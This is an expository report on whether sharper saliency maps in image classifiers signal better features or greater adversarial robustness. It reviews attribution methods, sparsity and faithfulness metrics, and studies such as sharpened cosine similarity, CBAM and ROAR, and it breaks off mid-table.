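# Whether sharp saliency maps indicate better features or greater robustness in image models

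## Attribution maps and how their sharpness is measured

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each pixel of an input image by its influence on a neural network's output. The network is usually an image classifier, which computes a score (a logit) for each class, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat", and then turns the logits into probabilities. Colouring the pixels by their attribution scores gives a heatmap, and people read its bright areas as the parts of the image that led to the answer. Engineers use these maps to look for mistakes in a single network and to compare two networks. When one network's maps look cleaner and follow the object more closely, they can seem to show that it has learned better features or is harder to fool, and this report examines whether they do.

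There is some evidence that people without training can pick the stronger of two networks from its saliency maps alone. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in which 54 online workers saw maps from two networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, for photographs that both had classified correctly. The workers compared the networks' reliability on a scale from −2 to +2. On average they favoured VGG-16, by 1.00 with one type of map and by 1.27 with another. VGG-16 was also the more accurate network, with a mean average precision (an accuracy score for photographs that can carry several labels) of 79.09, against 69.20 for AlexNet.

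But the study compared only one pair of networks, and it doesn't show how the workers would have done with two others. Any visible difference favouring VGG-16 would have given the same result. A hospital that picks a model for its tidy maps could end up with the less accurate of two candidates, or the one that a slightly altered image fools more easily. Researchers face a similar choice when they propose a new network component. *Exploring the Sharpened Cosine Similarity* (2023), for example, examines whether a replacement for the convolution (the standard filtering step in image networks) improves interpretability, accuracy, efficiency and adversarial robustness. In such a study, a clean map can easily be mistaken for evidence of the last three.

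### Five ways to compute a map

The simplest map is the input gradient, the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier. If the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, then the size of each weight in $w_c$ measures how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

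$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

A single backward pass through the network computes the derivative of the logit with respect to every pixel value. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the one with the largest absolute value. A pixel is bright in the map if a tiny change to it would change the logit a lot.

For ordinary networks these maps look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that the derivative at a single pixel can swing widely while the image changes by an amount that nobody can see. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times, compute the input gradient $M_c$ each time, and average:

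$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big).$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and that averaging more than 50 samples made little further difference. The averaged maps look much cleaner, but they leave open whether the specks are meaningless local fluctuations in the gradient or whether the network really depends on pixels scattered across the image, in which case smoothing hides that dependence. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that the random noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values, and that the gradients of these out-of-range images add their own noise, up to 12.62% of the map in a simple experiment.

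A different weakness of the input gradient is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but it has already flattened out at $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and the only input there is gets no credit. Integrated gradients, their alternative, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the real image $x$:

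$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. Attributions computed this way always sum to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral well enough.

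Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always gives equal credit to inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, accepts that such results strengthen the case for integrated gradients but notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The baseline is also a choice, and it visibly affects the attribution map. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero at every black pixel, so a black ball on a white background gets no attribution, however much the network depends on it.

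Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of small filters, and each filter produces a coarse grid of activations, a feature map. Selvaraju and colleagues take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, weight each by the average gradient of the logit $y^c$ over its $Z$ cells, add them up and keep the positive part:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

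For AlexNet and VGG-16, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. This stretching is why Grad-CAM maps show soft blobs. A network whose last convolutional layer has a finer grid can produce tighter blobs for that reason alone, so anyone comparing two architectures by Grad-CAM has to account for grid size.

Occlusion uses no gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) cover one part of the image at a time and record how the classifier's output changes. The resulting map shows the measured effect of covering each part. The method is slow because each position of the cover needs its own pass through the network, and the size of the cover limits the map's detail.

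The look of a map also depends on how the researcher draws it. Smilkov and colleagues report that a few pixels with extreme gradients can leave the rest of a map almost entirely black, and that capping values at the 99th percentile makes the structure visible again. Multiplying the gradient by the image also makes maps look sharper, partly because the edges of the photograph then show through. Among the methods they compared, guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient travels back through the network, gave the sharpest maps, though it often failed on plain backgrounds. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) notes that earlier tests found guided backpropagation's maps stay much the same when researchers randomise the network. Because none of these choices changes the network, a comparison between two networks means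 little unless the method, its settings and the drawing are identical for both.

### Sparsity, localisation, input alignment and faithfulness

"Sharp" is an everyday word, and it runs together several properties that need separate measurements.

Sparsity is the degree to which a map concentrates its total score in few pixels, wherever those pixels lie. One measure is the share of gradient components below a fixed threshold, which Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, use at several thresholds. They need a threshold because even their sparsest maps contain hardly any exact zeros, only a great many values close to zero. Another measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income: it is 0 when all pixels have the same score and approaches 1 when a single pixel has everything. A third is the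 Hoyer index, which comes from Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*. For a map $x$ with $d$ pixels it is

$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1},$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|x\|_2$ the square root of the sum of the squares. It equals 1 when only one pixel is non-zero and 0 when all pixels have the same magnitude.

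The difference between the measures matters most when two networks have gradients of different overall size. A uniformly weaker gradient counts as sparser under a fixed threshold, while the Hoyer and Gini indices do not depend on scale. For example, dividing all of a network's logits by ten changes neither its predicted classes nor the pattern of its attribution maps. But every gradient shrinks to a tenth of its former size, so many more components fall below the threshold and sparsity by that measure increases greatly. A viewer would see no difference, because plotting software normally rescales each map to the same range of brightness.

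*Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) notes that the Hoyer index meets every standard criterion for a sparsity measure except one: repeating the whole list of numbers changes its value. The change is tiny for maps with tens of thousands of pixels.

Localisation is the degree to which the high scores fall inside a region that people have marked as relevant, usually the outline of the object or a box around it. The common measure is intersection over union. One selects the brightest pixels $P$, takes the marked region $M$, and computes

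$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap M|}{|P \cup M|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two do not touch. Somebody has to decide how many pixels count as bright. Selvaraju and colleagues, for instance, keep everything above 15% of the maximum and draw a box around the largest connected piece. The pointing game avoids that decision. It takes only the single brightest pixel and scores a hit if the pixel lies on the object, and the final score is the share of hits.

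Both measures depend on the method as well as on the network. When Selvaraju and colleagues ran two methods on the same VGG-16, the resulting boxes missed the object in 61.12% of photographs with the input gradient and 56.51% with Grad-CAM. They also report figures for a modified VGG-16 whose maps come from CAM, an older method that Grad-CAM reduces to on networks of that design. With five guesses allowed per image, the modified network had a slightly lower localization error than the original (45.14% against 46.41%) but a slightly higher classification error (12.20% against 10.89%).

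High localisation is not always a virtue. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlight the leaf under the insect. The leaf may well have helped the network, but a measure that rewards attribution inside the box penalises the map for showing it. The location of the scores can also reveal a problem with the network. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on images from a search engine, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team balanced the training set, accuracy on more balanced test images rose from 82% to 90%. A person could recognise the problem from where the scores fell and from knowing that hair should not matter, regardless of how sharp the maps were.

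Input alignment is how closely the input gradient resembles the image. Researchers measure it with the normalised inner product of the two. A map with high alignment looks like a faint drawing of the image, and viewers readily call it sharp even if its scores are spread over half the image.

A four-pixel example shows how much these properties can differ. The first two pixels are the object and the last two are the background. Map A is (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9) and Map B is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Both sum to 1. For Map A, the square root of the sum of squares is about 0.906, so the Hoyer index is (2 − 1.104)/(2 − 1), or about 0.90. For Map B, the square root is 0.583 and the index is about 0.29. The last column of the table shows Map B with every value divided by ten.

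| Measure | Map A | Map B | Map B ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels below 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Gini index | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hoyer index | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| IoU of the top two pixels with the object | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pointing game | miss | hit | hit |

Map A is much sparser than Map B and lies entirely on the background. Map B is diffuse, and its two highest scores are exactly on the object. By the threshold measure, the weakened copy of Map B is sparser than Map A, although it has the same pattern as the original Map B.

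The measures in the table can't show which map is correct, because none of them involves the network. Faithfulness is how correctly a map shows which pixels the output depends on. Suppose the network is linear and its weights are (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9). Then Map A is perfectly faithful to a network that ignores the object, and Map B wrongly suggests that the network uses it. If the weights are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), Map B is faithful and Map A wrongly suggests that the network ignores the object. Nobody can read the weights off a deep network like this, and people who use input gradients assume that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in order to test it.

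Most tests of faithfulness delete pixels and measure how the output changes. Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps with occlusion results on 2,510 photographs and found rank correlations of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). They count this in favour of Grad-CAM, which did agree more closely with occlusion than guided backpropagation did, but 0.254 is still a weak correlation. A more popular test, incremental deletion, removes pixels in order of their attribution and measures how fast the output falls.

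Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, find two faults with testing a map by deleting pixels and measuring how far the network's output falls. First, the network never saw images with missing pixels in training, so its output may fall because the image is unfamiliar and not because the deleted pixels were important. Second, the score depends directly on the size of the outputs, so networks that differ in confidence get different scores for maps of the same quality, which makes the test unsuitable for comparing networks. Hooker and colleagues addressed the first fault with ROAR (remove and retrain), which trains new networks on the images with deleted pixels. But the score then describes the new networks instead of the original one, and the shape of the deleted regions can reveal the class.

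Hesse and colleagues propose a test that allows comparison between networks. They divide the image into patches, delete one patch at a time, and compute the rank correlation between the fall in the logit and the total attribution in the patch. Beforehand, they train the network a little further with one random patch missing from half of the training images, so that it is used to missing patches. Accuracy barely changes (a ResNet-50, a widely used network, went from 76.12% to 76.92%). Because the test uses only ranks, the network's confidence does not affect the score. However, the test cannot measure the joint effect of several patches or the pattern within a patch, so it largely misses the fine-grained sharpness that is most noticeable in an input gradient.

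### What the map should predict

"Better features", like "sharp", can mean several things. One is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Another is transfer, which researchers measure by training a new classifier on the network's internal features for a different task. A third is performance on changed data. Robustness to image corruption is the accuracy that remains after noise, blur or heavy compression that was not chosen to target the network. Distribution shift is broader and covers any difference between the training data and the data on which people test or use the model, such as new cameras, hospitals or photographs.

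Even a mild shift in the test data lowers accuracy. Recht and colleagues (2018) collected new test images for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, following the original procedure as closely as they could. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) reports that accuracy fell by roughly 4 to 15 percentage points across about thirty models, from 97.1% to 93.0% for one of the best and from 93.6% to 85.3% for a VGG-16. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. Clean accuracy is therefore already an easily measured predictor for this kind of shift, and an attribution map would be useful only if it improved on that prediction.

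Adversarial robustness describes a model's worst-case behaviour, measured as either the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction or the accuracy that remains when an attacker can make any change up to a fixed size. The usual test is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss (its measure of error) with respect to the pixels and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change then exceeds the budget, the attacker replaces the image with the nearest one allowed. Lunk and colleagues use 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 levels. This is an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which limits the largest single change; an $\ell_2$ budget limits the overall Euclidean size of the change. PGD can miss attacks that would succeed, so accuracy under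 PGD is an upper limit on the true figure. The simplest attribution map uses a similar gradient, but of the logit instead of the loss, which is one reason to expect some link between maps and robustness.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning. At each step the trainer first perturbs the images, typically by PGD, and then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to classify the perturbed versions correctly:

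$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $y_i$ the correct label of image $x_i$, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ the budget. The gain in robustness usually comes at a cost in clean accuracy. Lunk and colleagues saw this trade-off in networks they trained on CIFAR-10, and again in networks that Salman and colleagues (2020) had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A map that reliably pointed to the more robust of two such networks would often be pointing to the less accurate one.

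A map's stability is a separate property. Chang and Lipson describe an experiment in which Ghorbani and colleagues (2017) used a similar gradient-based search to change the map. Changes to the image too small to see moved the map's bright area from a butterfly to the leaves behind it, while the network still classified the image as a monarch butterfly.

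## Comparing architectures by their attribution maps

Researchers who propose a new network component often show a few attribution maps beside its accuracy figures and treat cleaner maps as evidence in its favour. *Exploring the Sharpened Cosine Similarity*, by Wu, Lu, Raff and Holt, is a useful example because the team stated what they expected from the cleaner maps, tested it, and then repeated the test.

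### Sharpened cosine similarity

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel $k$, across the image and computes its dot product with the patch $s$ underneath. The result is large when the patch resembles the kernel, but also when the patch is merely bright. Cosine similarity removes the effect of brightness by dividing by the lengths of both vectors, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. Rohrer, who proposed the new layer, sharpens the cosine by raising it to a power $p$ and keeping its sign:

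$$\mathrm{SCS}(s,k) = \mathrm{sign}(s\cdot k)\left|\frac{s\cdot k}{(\|s\|+q)\,\|k\|}\right|^{p}.$$

The small positive number $q$ prevents division by almost zero when the patch is nearly black. The network learns $p$ during training. With $p = 3$, a similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.729 and a similarity of 0.3 becomes 0.027, so the ratio between them grows from 3 to 27.

Wu and colleagues replaced the convolutions with this layer in two networks, Rohrer100K (about 100,000 parameters) and ResNet18 (11.6 million), and trained them on CIFAR-10. They also kept or removed the ReLU and varied the pooling step, which shrinks a feature map by keeping one value from each small window. All versions of a network started from the same random weights. The new layer hardly changed the accuracy. The best convolutional version of Rohrer100K reached 80.32%, and the best version with sharpened cosine similarity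 reached 80.26%. For ResNet18, the figures were 82.25% and 83.06%.

The two networks' input gradients did look different. In the team's main example, a photograph of an aeroplane, the convolutional network's map shows scattered specks, while the other network's map follows the aircraft's triangular shape. The team judged the maps by eye and computed no score for sparsity or localisation. From such examples, they concluded that the new layer tends to produce more interpretable representations, which depend on more critical parts of the image.

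They expected networks with more interpretable representations, which respond to true features more than to noise, to be more robust to attack. The first results were consistent with this. Under PGD attacks of increasing strength, the accuracy of both architectures fell more slowly with the new layer than with convolutions. Wu and colleagues had expected this robustness because of the maps, and they took it as a reason to trust the maps and as further evidence that the layer makes networks more interpretable.

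### The repeats

The team then tested four more sizes of Rohrer network, with about 25,000 to 583,000 parameters, and retrained Rohrer100K from new starting weights. They also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels a side. For the Rohrer networks they added a third kind of layer, the sharpened dot product, which applies the learned exponent to an ordinary convolution without dividing by length. The table gives the best test accuracy (in per cent) among the versions with each kind of layer.

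| Network | Convolution | Sharpened cosine similarity | Sharpened dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohrer25K | 76.09 | 77.45 | 78.18 |
| Rohrer47K | 79.78 | 78.93 | 79.72 |
| Rohrer68K | 83.60 | 82.58 | 83.03 |
| Rohrer100K, new weights | 83.47 | 82.52 | 83.76 |
| Rohrer583K | 85.87 | 86.34 | 85.85 |
| ResNet18, enlarged images | 92.87 | 92.19 | training failed |

No layer is consistently better, and the gaps between convolution and sharpened cosine similarity are all below 1.4 points. The convolutional Rohrer100K differed by more than any of these gaps from its own first run, which reached 80.32%.

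The sparser maps mostly reappeared, although the published examples are inconsistent. For a photograph of a ship, the sharpened dot product gave the sparsest maps, but they highlighted the bottom left of the picture, which Wu and colleagues could not explain. For a fighter jet, neither the convolutional maps nor those of sharpened cosine similarity showed anything recognisable. For a bird, all three layers gave very similar maps.

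The sharpened dot product produced maps much more like those of sharpened cosine similarity than those of convolution. Both sharpened layers use the exponent, but only sharpened cosine similarity normalises, so the team concluded that the exponent makes the maps sparse. Calculus supports this conclusion. If a patch matches a kernel with similarity $c > 0$, the derivative of $c^p$ is $p\,c^{p-1}$. With $p = 3$ this is 2.43 for a strong match of 0.9 and 0.03 for a weak match of 0.1, so the strong match passes back 81 times as much gradient. With $p = 1$ both pass back the same amount. An exponent above 1 can therefore darken most of an input gradient map, whatever the kernels have learned. A complete ablation would also include maps from networks that normalise without an exponent. Wu and colleagues trained Rohrer100K with $p$ fixed at 1, but reported only its accuracy (76.04% with ReLU, 56.58%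 without).

The advantage under attack did not recur across the Rohrer networks. The two versions most robust to PGD used convolution and the sharpened dot product, respectively, each with ReLU and pooling that keeps the value of largest magnitude. Both were more robust than the best version with sharpened cosine similarity. When the team attacked the retrained Rohrer100K, the same two versions were again the most robust, and the others showed no significant difference between layers.

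But these two versions were also much less accurate. On Rohrer25K they scored 13.01% and 10.00%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that labels every image "aeroplane" also scores 10%. No attack can change its output, so its accuracy stays at 10% and exceeds a normal network's once an attack pushes the normal network below 10%. Such a flat curve is not evidence of robust features, because the network has no useful features. On the three largest Rohrer networks, the same combinations scored between 67.62% and 76.79%, so they had learned something, and some may have been more robust. They were still 7 to 16 points less accurate than the best convolutional version of the same network. A fair test would compare networks with similar clean accuracy.

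Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its mean and spread over a batch of images, complicated the results for ResNet18. Without it, the convolutional versions trained on enlarged images were noticeably more robust than the versions with sharpened cosine similarity. With it, the best version with sharpened cosine similarity had a small but consistent lead. This was because batch normalisation made the convolutional networks less robust and didn't affect the robustness of those with sharpened cosine similarity. Every ResNet18 in the first round of experiments had batch normalisation, so the early lead of sharpened cosine similarity may partly reflect this effect. The Rohrer networks don't use batch normalisation, so their early result needs another explanation, and chance in a single training run is an obvious candidate.

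Nobody could have predicted this reversal from the maps, because the contrast between the two architectures' maps stayed the same while the order of robustness changed. For a photograph of a B-2 bomber, all eight versions with sharpened cosine similarity gave nearly the same map, which traced the bomber's jagged lower edge, whether or not they had batch normalisation. None of the four convolutional versions gave a map that the team could interpret. Wu and colleagues still list greater robustness "in certain environments" among the layer's possible benefits, but they consider the differences so far too small to matter to practitioners.

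### Attention modules and Grad-CAM pictures

An attention module is a small sub-network that computes weights for a network's features and multiplies the features by them. Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, proposed a module that does this twice. For a stack of feature maps $F$, it first computes a weight for each map and then a weight for each position:

$$F' = M_c(F)\otimes F, \qquad F'' = M_s(F')\otimes F',$$

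where $\otimes$ multiplies element by element. These weights are part of the network's computation, unlike an attribution map, which a researcher computes afterwards. The module reduced the error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 24.56% to 22.66%. It also helped when the team used the network as the basis of an object detector, whose mean average precision on the COCO photographs rose from 27.0 to 28.1. There is good evidence, then, that the features improved in two of the senses that matter here, clean accuracy and transfer.

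Woo and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to explain that improvement. They observed that the maps of the network with CBAM covered the target objects better, and conjectured that the gain in accuracy came from accurate attention and from suppressing irrelevant clutter. *Convolutional Block Attention Module* (2018), the conference version of the paper, shows maps for 16 photographs, and in all of them the network with CBAM gives the correct class a higher probability than the two networks it is compared with. Since the module lowered the overall error by only about two points, these photographs are probably not a typical sample.

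The conference version adds a user study on 50 randomly selected images that both the plain network and the CBAM network had classified correctly. For each image, 25 respondents saw the region where each network's Grad-CAM map exceeded 0.6 and chose the one that seemed more class-discriminative. Of the 1,250 votes, 667 went to CBAM, 288 to the plain network and 295 to neither. The votes are much better evidence of how the maps look to people than the pictures are. But they measure opinion instead of overlap with the object, and they can't show whether better maps go with correct answers, because the team left out every image that either network got wrong. The team did not test robustness to attacks or corruption.

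The tidier maps could also have a more mechanical explanation. Grad-CAM adds up feature maps from the last convolutional layer, and CBAM multiplies feature maps of this kind by a weight for each position, so a low weight can directly darken part of the heatmap. CBAM may well improve the features too, but the heatmap alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

### Driving networks

Attribution maps are common in research on automated driving, where developers want some assurance that steering depends on the road. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey, notes that attention modules are difficult to assess separately from the rest of the system, so researchers often evaluate them qualitatively.

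*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a lane-keeping controller in which 19 control neurons with 253 connections turn 32 image features into steering commands. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani said that these networks focus on the kerbside and the horizon, and called this "highly desirable". The team published a viewer with the maps for all the recorded test drives, so readers do not depend on a few chosen frames. They also measured how similar the maps remained as input noise increased. This measures the map's stability, but a stable map can still highlight pixels that the network hardly uses.

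The team tested robustness separately by driving with their controller and three other kinds of network, first without added noise and then at three increasing levels of it. An LSTM, a widely used network with memory, had the best results on recorded data but did not drive properly with noise added. These drives support the claim of robustness independently of the maps. The maps suggest a reason for the controller's success, but the four networks differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate it. MIT CSAIL's *These neural networks know what they're doing* goes further in its later interpretation, crediting such networks with focused attention on the "true causal structure of a task".

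Newer lane-keeping papers continue the practice but differ on what a good map looks like. *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025) treats consistent attention to the horizon as a sign of stable, task-relevant focus. *Neuronal Stochastic Attention Circuit (NSAC) for Probabilistic Representation Learning* (2026) instead favours a network whose Grad-CAM maps cover the full curve of the road, and tests robustness separately by changing the simulator's colours. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) adds noise to the camera images and examines how much the attention maps change. Unless researchers decide beforehand which part of the road should be bright, a tidy map can count as a success whether it highlights the horizon or the full curve.

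*TuringPAI* (November 2026), by the Foundation Model Team at the carmaker XPeng, makes a more cautious comparison between two versions of a compact driving model. One version passes all of its visual information to a language model, and the other first condenses it into a much smaller set of features. The team used integrated gradients to attribute the car's planned path to pixels in seven camera views. They show 49 pairs of maps from seven scenes but computed no score for them. The condensed version's maps tend to be more concentrated around important objects and weaker over sky, buildings and vegetation, although this varies between cameras. In one scene they also show a pedestrian or cyclist who is less apparent in the other version's maps. The team calls this a qualitative difference and suggests only that it may indicate an additional visual cue.

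The full and condensed versions drove almost equally well. Over six seconds, the average sideways error was 0.1591 metres for the full version and 0.1572 for the condensed one, while the error along the direction of travel rose from 0.9858 to 0.9910 metres. In simulation, the share of frames with a detected collision failure went from 0.258% to 0.263%. The condensed version used far less visual information, which is a real engineering result, but its more concentrated maps did not come with clearly better driving. The team reports no test with attacked or corrupted images.

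Both versions' maps are weaker in the dark surroundings of the night scene. If the team used the common black baseline, integrated gradients would give dark pixels little attribution even if the model relied on them.

### The argument in three premises

To get from a sharper map to a more robust network, one needs three premises:

1. The map shows what the network uses.
2. A network that uses fewer pixels, or better-placed ones, has better features.
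3. Better features make a network more robust.

Deletion tests can check whether a map shows what a network uses. The 2021 survey of drivers' attention describes a driving network by Kim and colleagues with such a test built in. The network groups the bright parts of an attention map into clusters, sets the attention weights of one cluster at a time to zero, and removes the cluster from the map if the steering does not change. Comparing two architectures also requires a method that is about equally faithful for both. Otherwise, the maps can differ for reasons unrelated to what the networks learned. The patch-deletion test by Hesse and colleagues allows this kind of comparison. Neither Wu and colleagues, nor Woo and colleagues, nor the XPeng team ran a deletion test on their maps.

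Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023), in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, tested whether one architecture can recognise an image from the pixels that another architecture's map highlights. They multiplied each image by its map, so that only the highlighted parts remained, and gave the result to other networks trained on the same data. One set of maps came from a vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers like ResNet's, and was made with a method that looks for pixels sufficient to preserve the prediction. With these maps, the transformer's own accuracy fell only from 89.92% to 88.83%, and the accuracy of EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network, fell from 77.27% to 73.10%. With Grad-CAM maps, accuracy fell to 58.56% for the transformer and 43.47% for EfficientNet-B5.

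The smaller drops suggest that the selected pixels carry class information that very different networks can use. This partly supports the maps, although Kadir and colleagues did not compare them with random masks of the same size. It is less encouraging for using the maps to rank networks. If EfficientNet-B5 can use the transformer's pixels almost as well as the whole image, then their location partly reflects where the informative parts of the photograph are. Two networks can both use that information and still differ in accuracy by more than 12 points.

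To show that fewer or better-placed pixels in a map mean better features, a researcher needs to score the maps and, separately, score the features by something that doesn't depend on the maps, such as accuracy, transfer or performance on changed data. The researcher can then check across many networks whether the two scores rise together. Even a clear correlation could come from architecture, as the exponent in sharpened cosine similarity suggests, so a stronger test keeps the learned features fixed and changes only how the network processes them. If the map still becomes sharper, its sharpness doesn't measure feature quality. Wu and colleagues found that clean accuracy stayed about the same when the maps became sparser, which suggests that sparser maps don't indicate higher accuracy, but they did not test transfer.

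The word "better" may also mean different things in the second and third premises. A feature may be better because it raises accuracy on ordinary photographs, or because it uses the part of the image a person would choose, but neither implies that it survives small changes to the image. A network that relies on one small patch has a very sparse map, and it fails when somebody covers the patch. A test of whether better features bring robustness should define "better", then attack networks that differ in that quality but have similar clean accuracy, with several training runs for each. A more direct experiment would train one group of networks to have sharper maps, train a second group without that goal, and attack both.

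## Tests on images whose informative pixels are known

The first premise, that the map shows what the network uses, is hard to check on ordinary photographs because nobody knows which pixels a trained network relies on. Researchers can instead remove pixels and train a new network on what is left, to find out whether the missing pixels carried information about the class. They can also build artificial images whose informative pixels they already know. Shah and colleagues did both, and each time they compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones.

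### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced the remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They rank the pixels of every training and test image by attribution score and replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. Then they train a new network of the same architecture from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. If the map ranked the important pixels first, accuracy should fall steeply, and at least more steeply than after a random ranking.

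When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of an already trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the first model's drop came from the images being unlike those it had trained on.

Three common methods, input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, ranked pixels worse than chance on ImageNet and on two collections of bird and food photographs, whatever fraction of pixels the team removed. SmoothGrad's maps look cleaner, but they ranked pixels no better than chance, and worse than a single noisy map did when the underlying method was the input gradient or integrated gradients. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the gradients before averaging them and one that takes their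 variance, did far better than chance.

However, a good ROAR score does not prove that a saliency map is faithful. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of the pixels from bird photographs in two ways, neither of which involved a network. Retrained accuracy was 70.99% after they deleted scattered random pixels but 28.15% after they deleted one random rectangle of the same total area, because scattered gaps are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than a large hole.

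A map with compact bright areas therefore has an advantage in ROAR even if it is no more faithful. Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring attribution maps before the test. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurred maps also scored better in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later version of the test meant to correct for other biases.

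### DiffROAR

ROAR examines only the top of the ranking. Shah and colleagues wanted to test whether pixels with larger gradients matter more than pixels with smaller ones, so they compared the two ends. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the values in each image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
2. Make two copies of the dataset. In one, keep the top $k$ per cent of the values in each image and set the rest to zero. In the other, keep only the bottom $k$ per cent.
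3. Train a new network on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

In symbols, for a ranking $\mathcal{A}$ and an architecture $M$,

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}_M(\mathcal{A},k) = \mathrm{PredPower}_M(\mathcal{A}_k^{\text{top}}) - \mathrm{PredPower}_M(\mathcal{A}_k^{\text{bot}}),$$

where PredPower is the best accuracy that a network of this architecture can reach on the masked images. Retraining gives an estimate of it. If a new network reaches 70% with the top tenth of the values and 50% with the bottom tenth, DiffROAR is 20 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative value means that the values with the smallest gradients are more useful for classification than those with the largest, so a user would do better to read the map upside down.

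Shah and colleagues used four datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers and no convolutions on SVHN and Fashion MNIST. They averaged each result over five runs.

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
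|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | fully connected | positive at every $k$ below 100% | positive, and roughly 10 to 30 points higher at $k$ = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST | fully connected | no better than random at most $k$ | positive at every $k$ below 100% |
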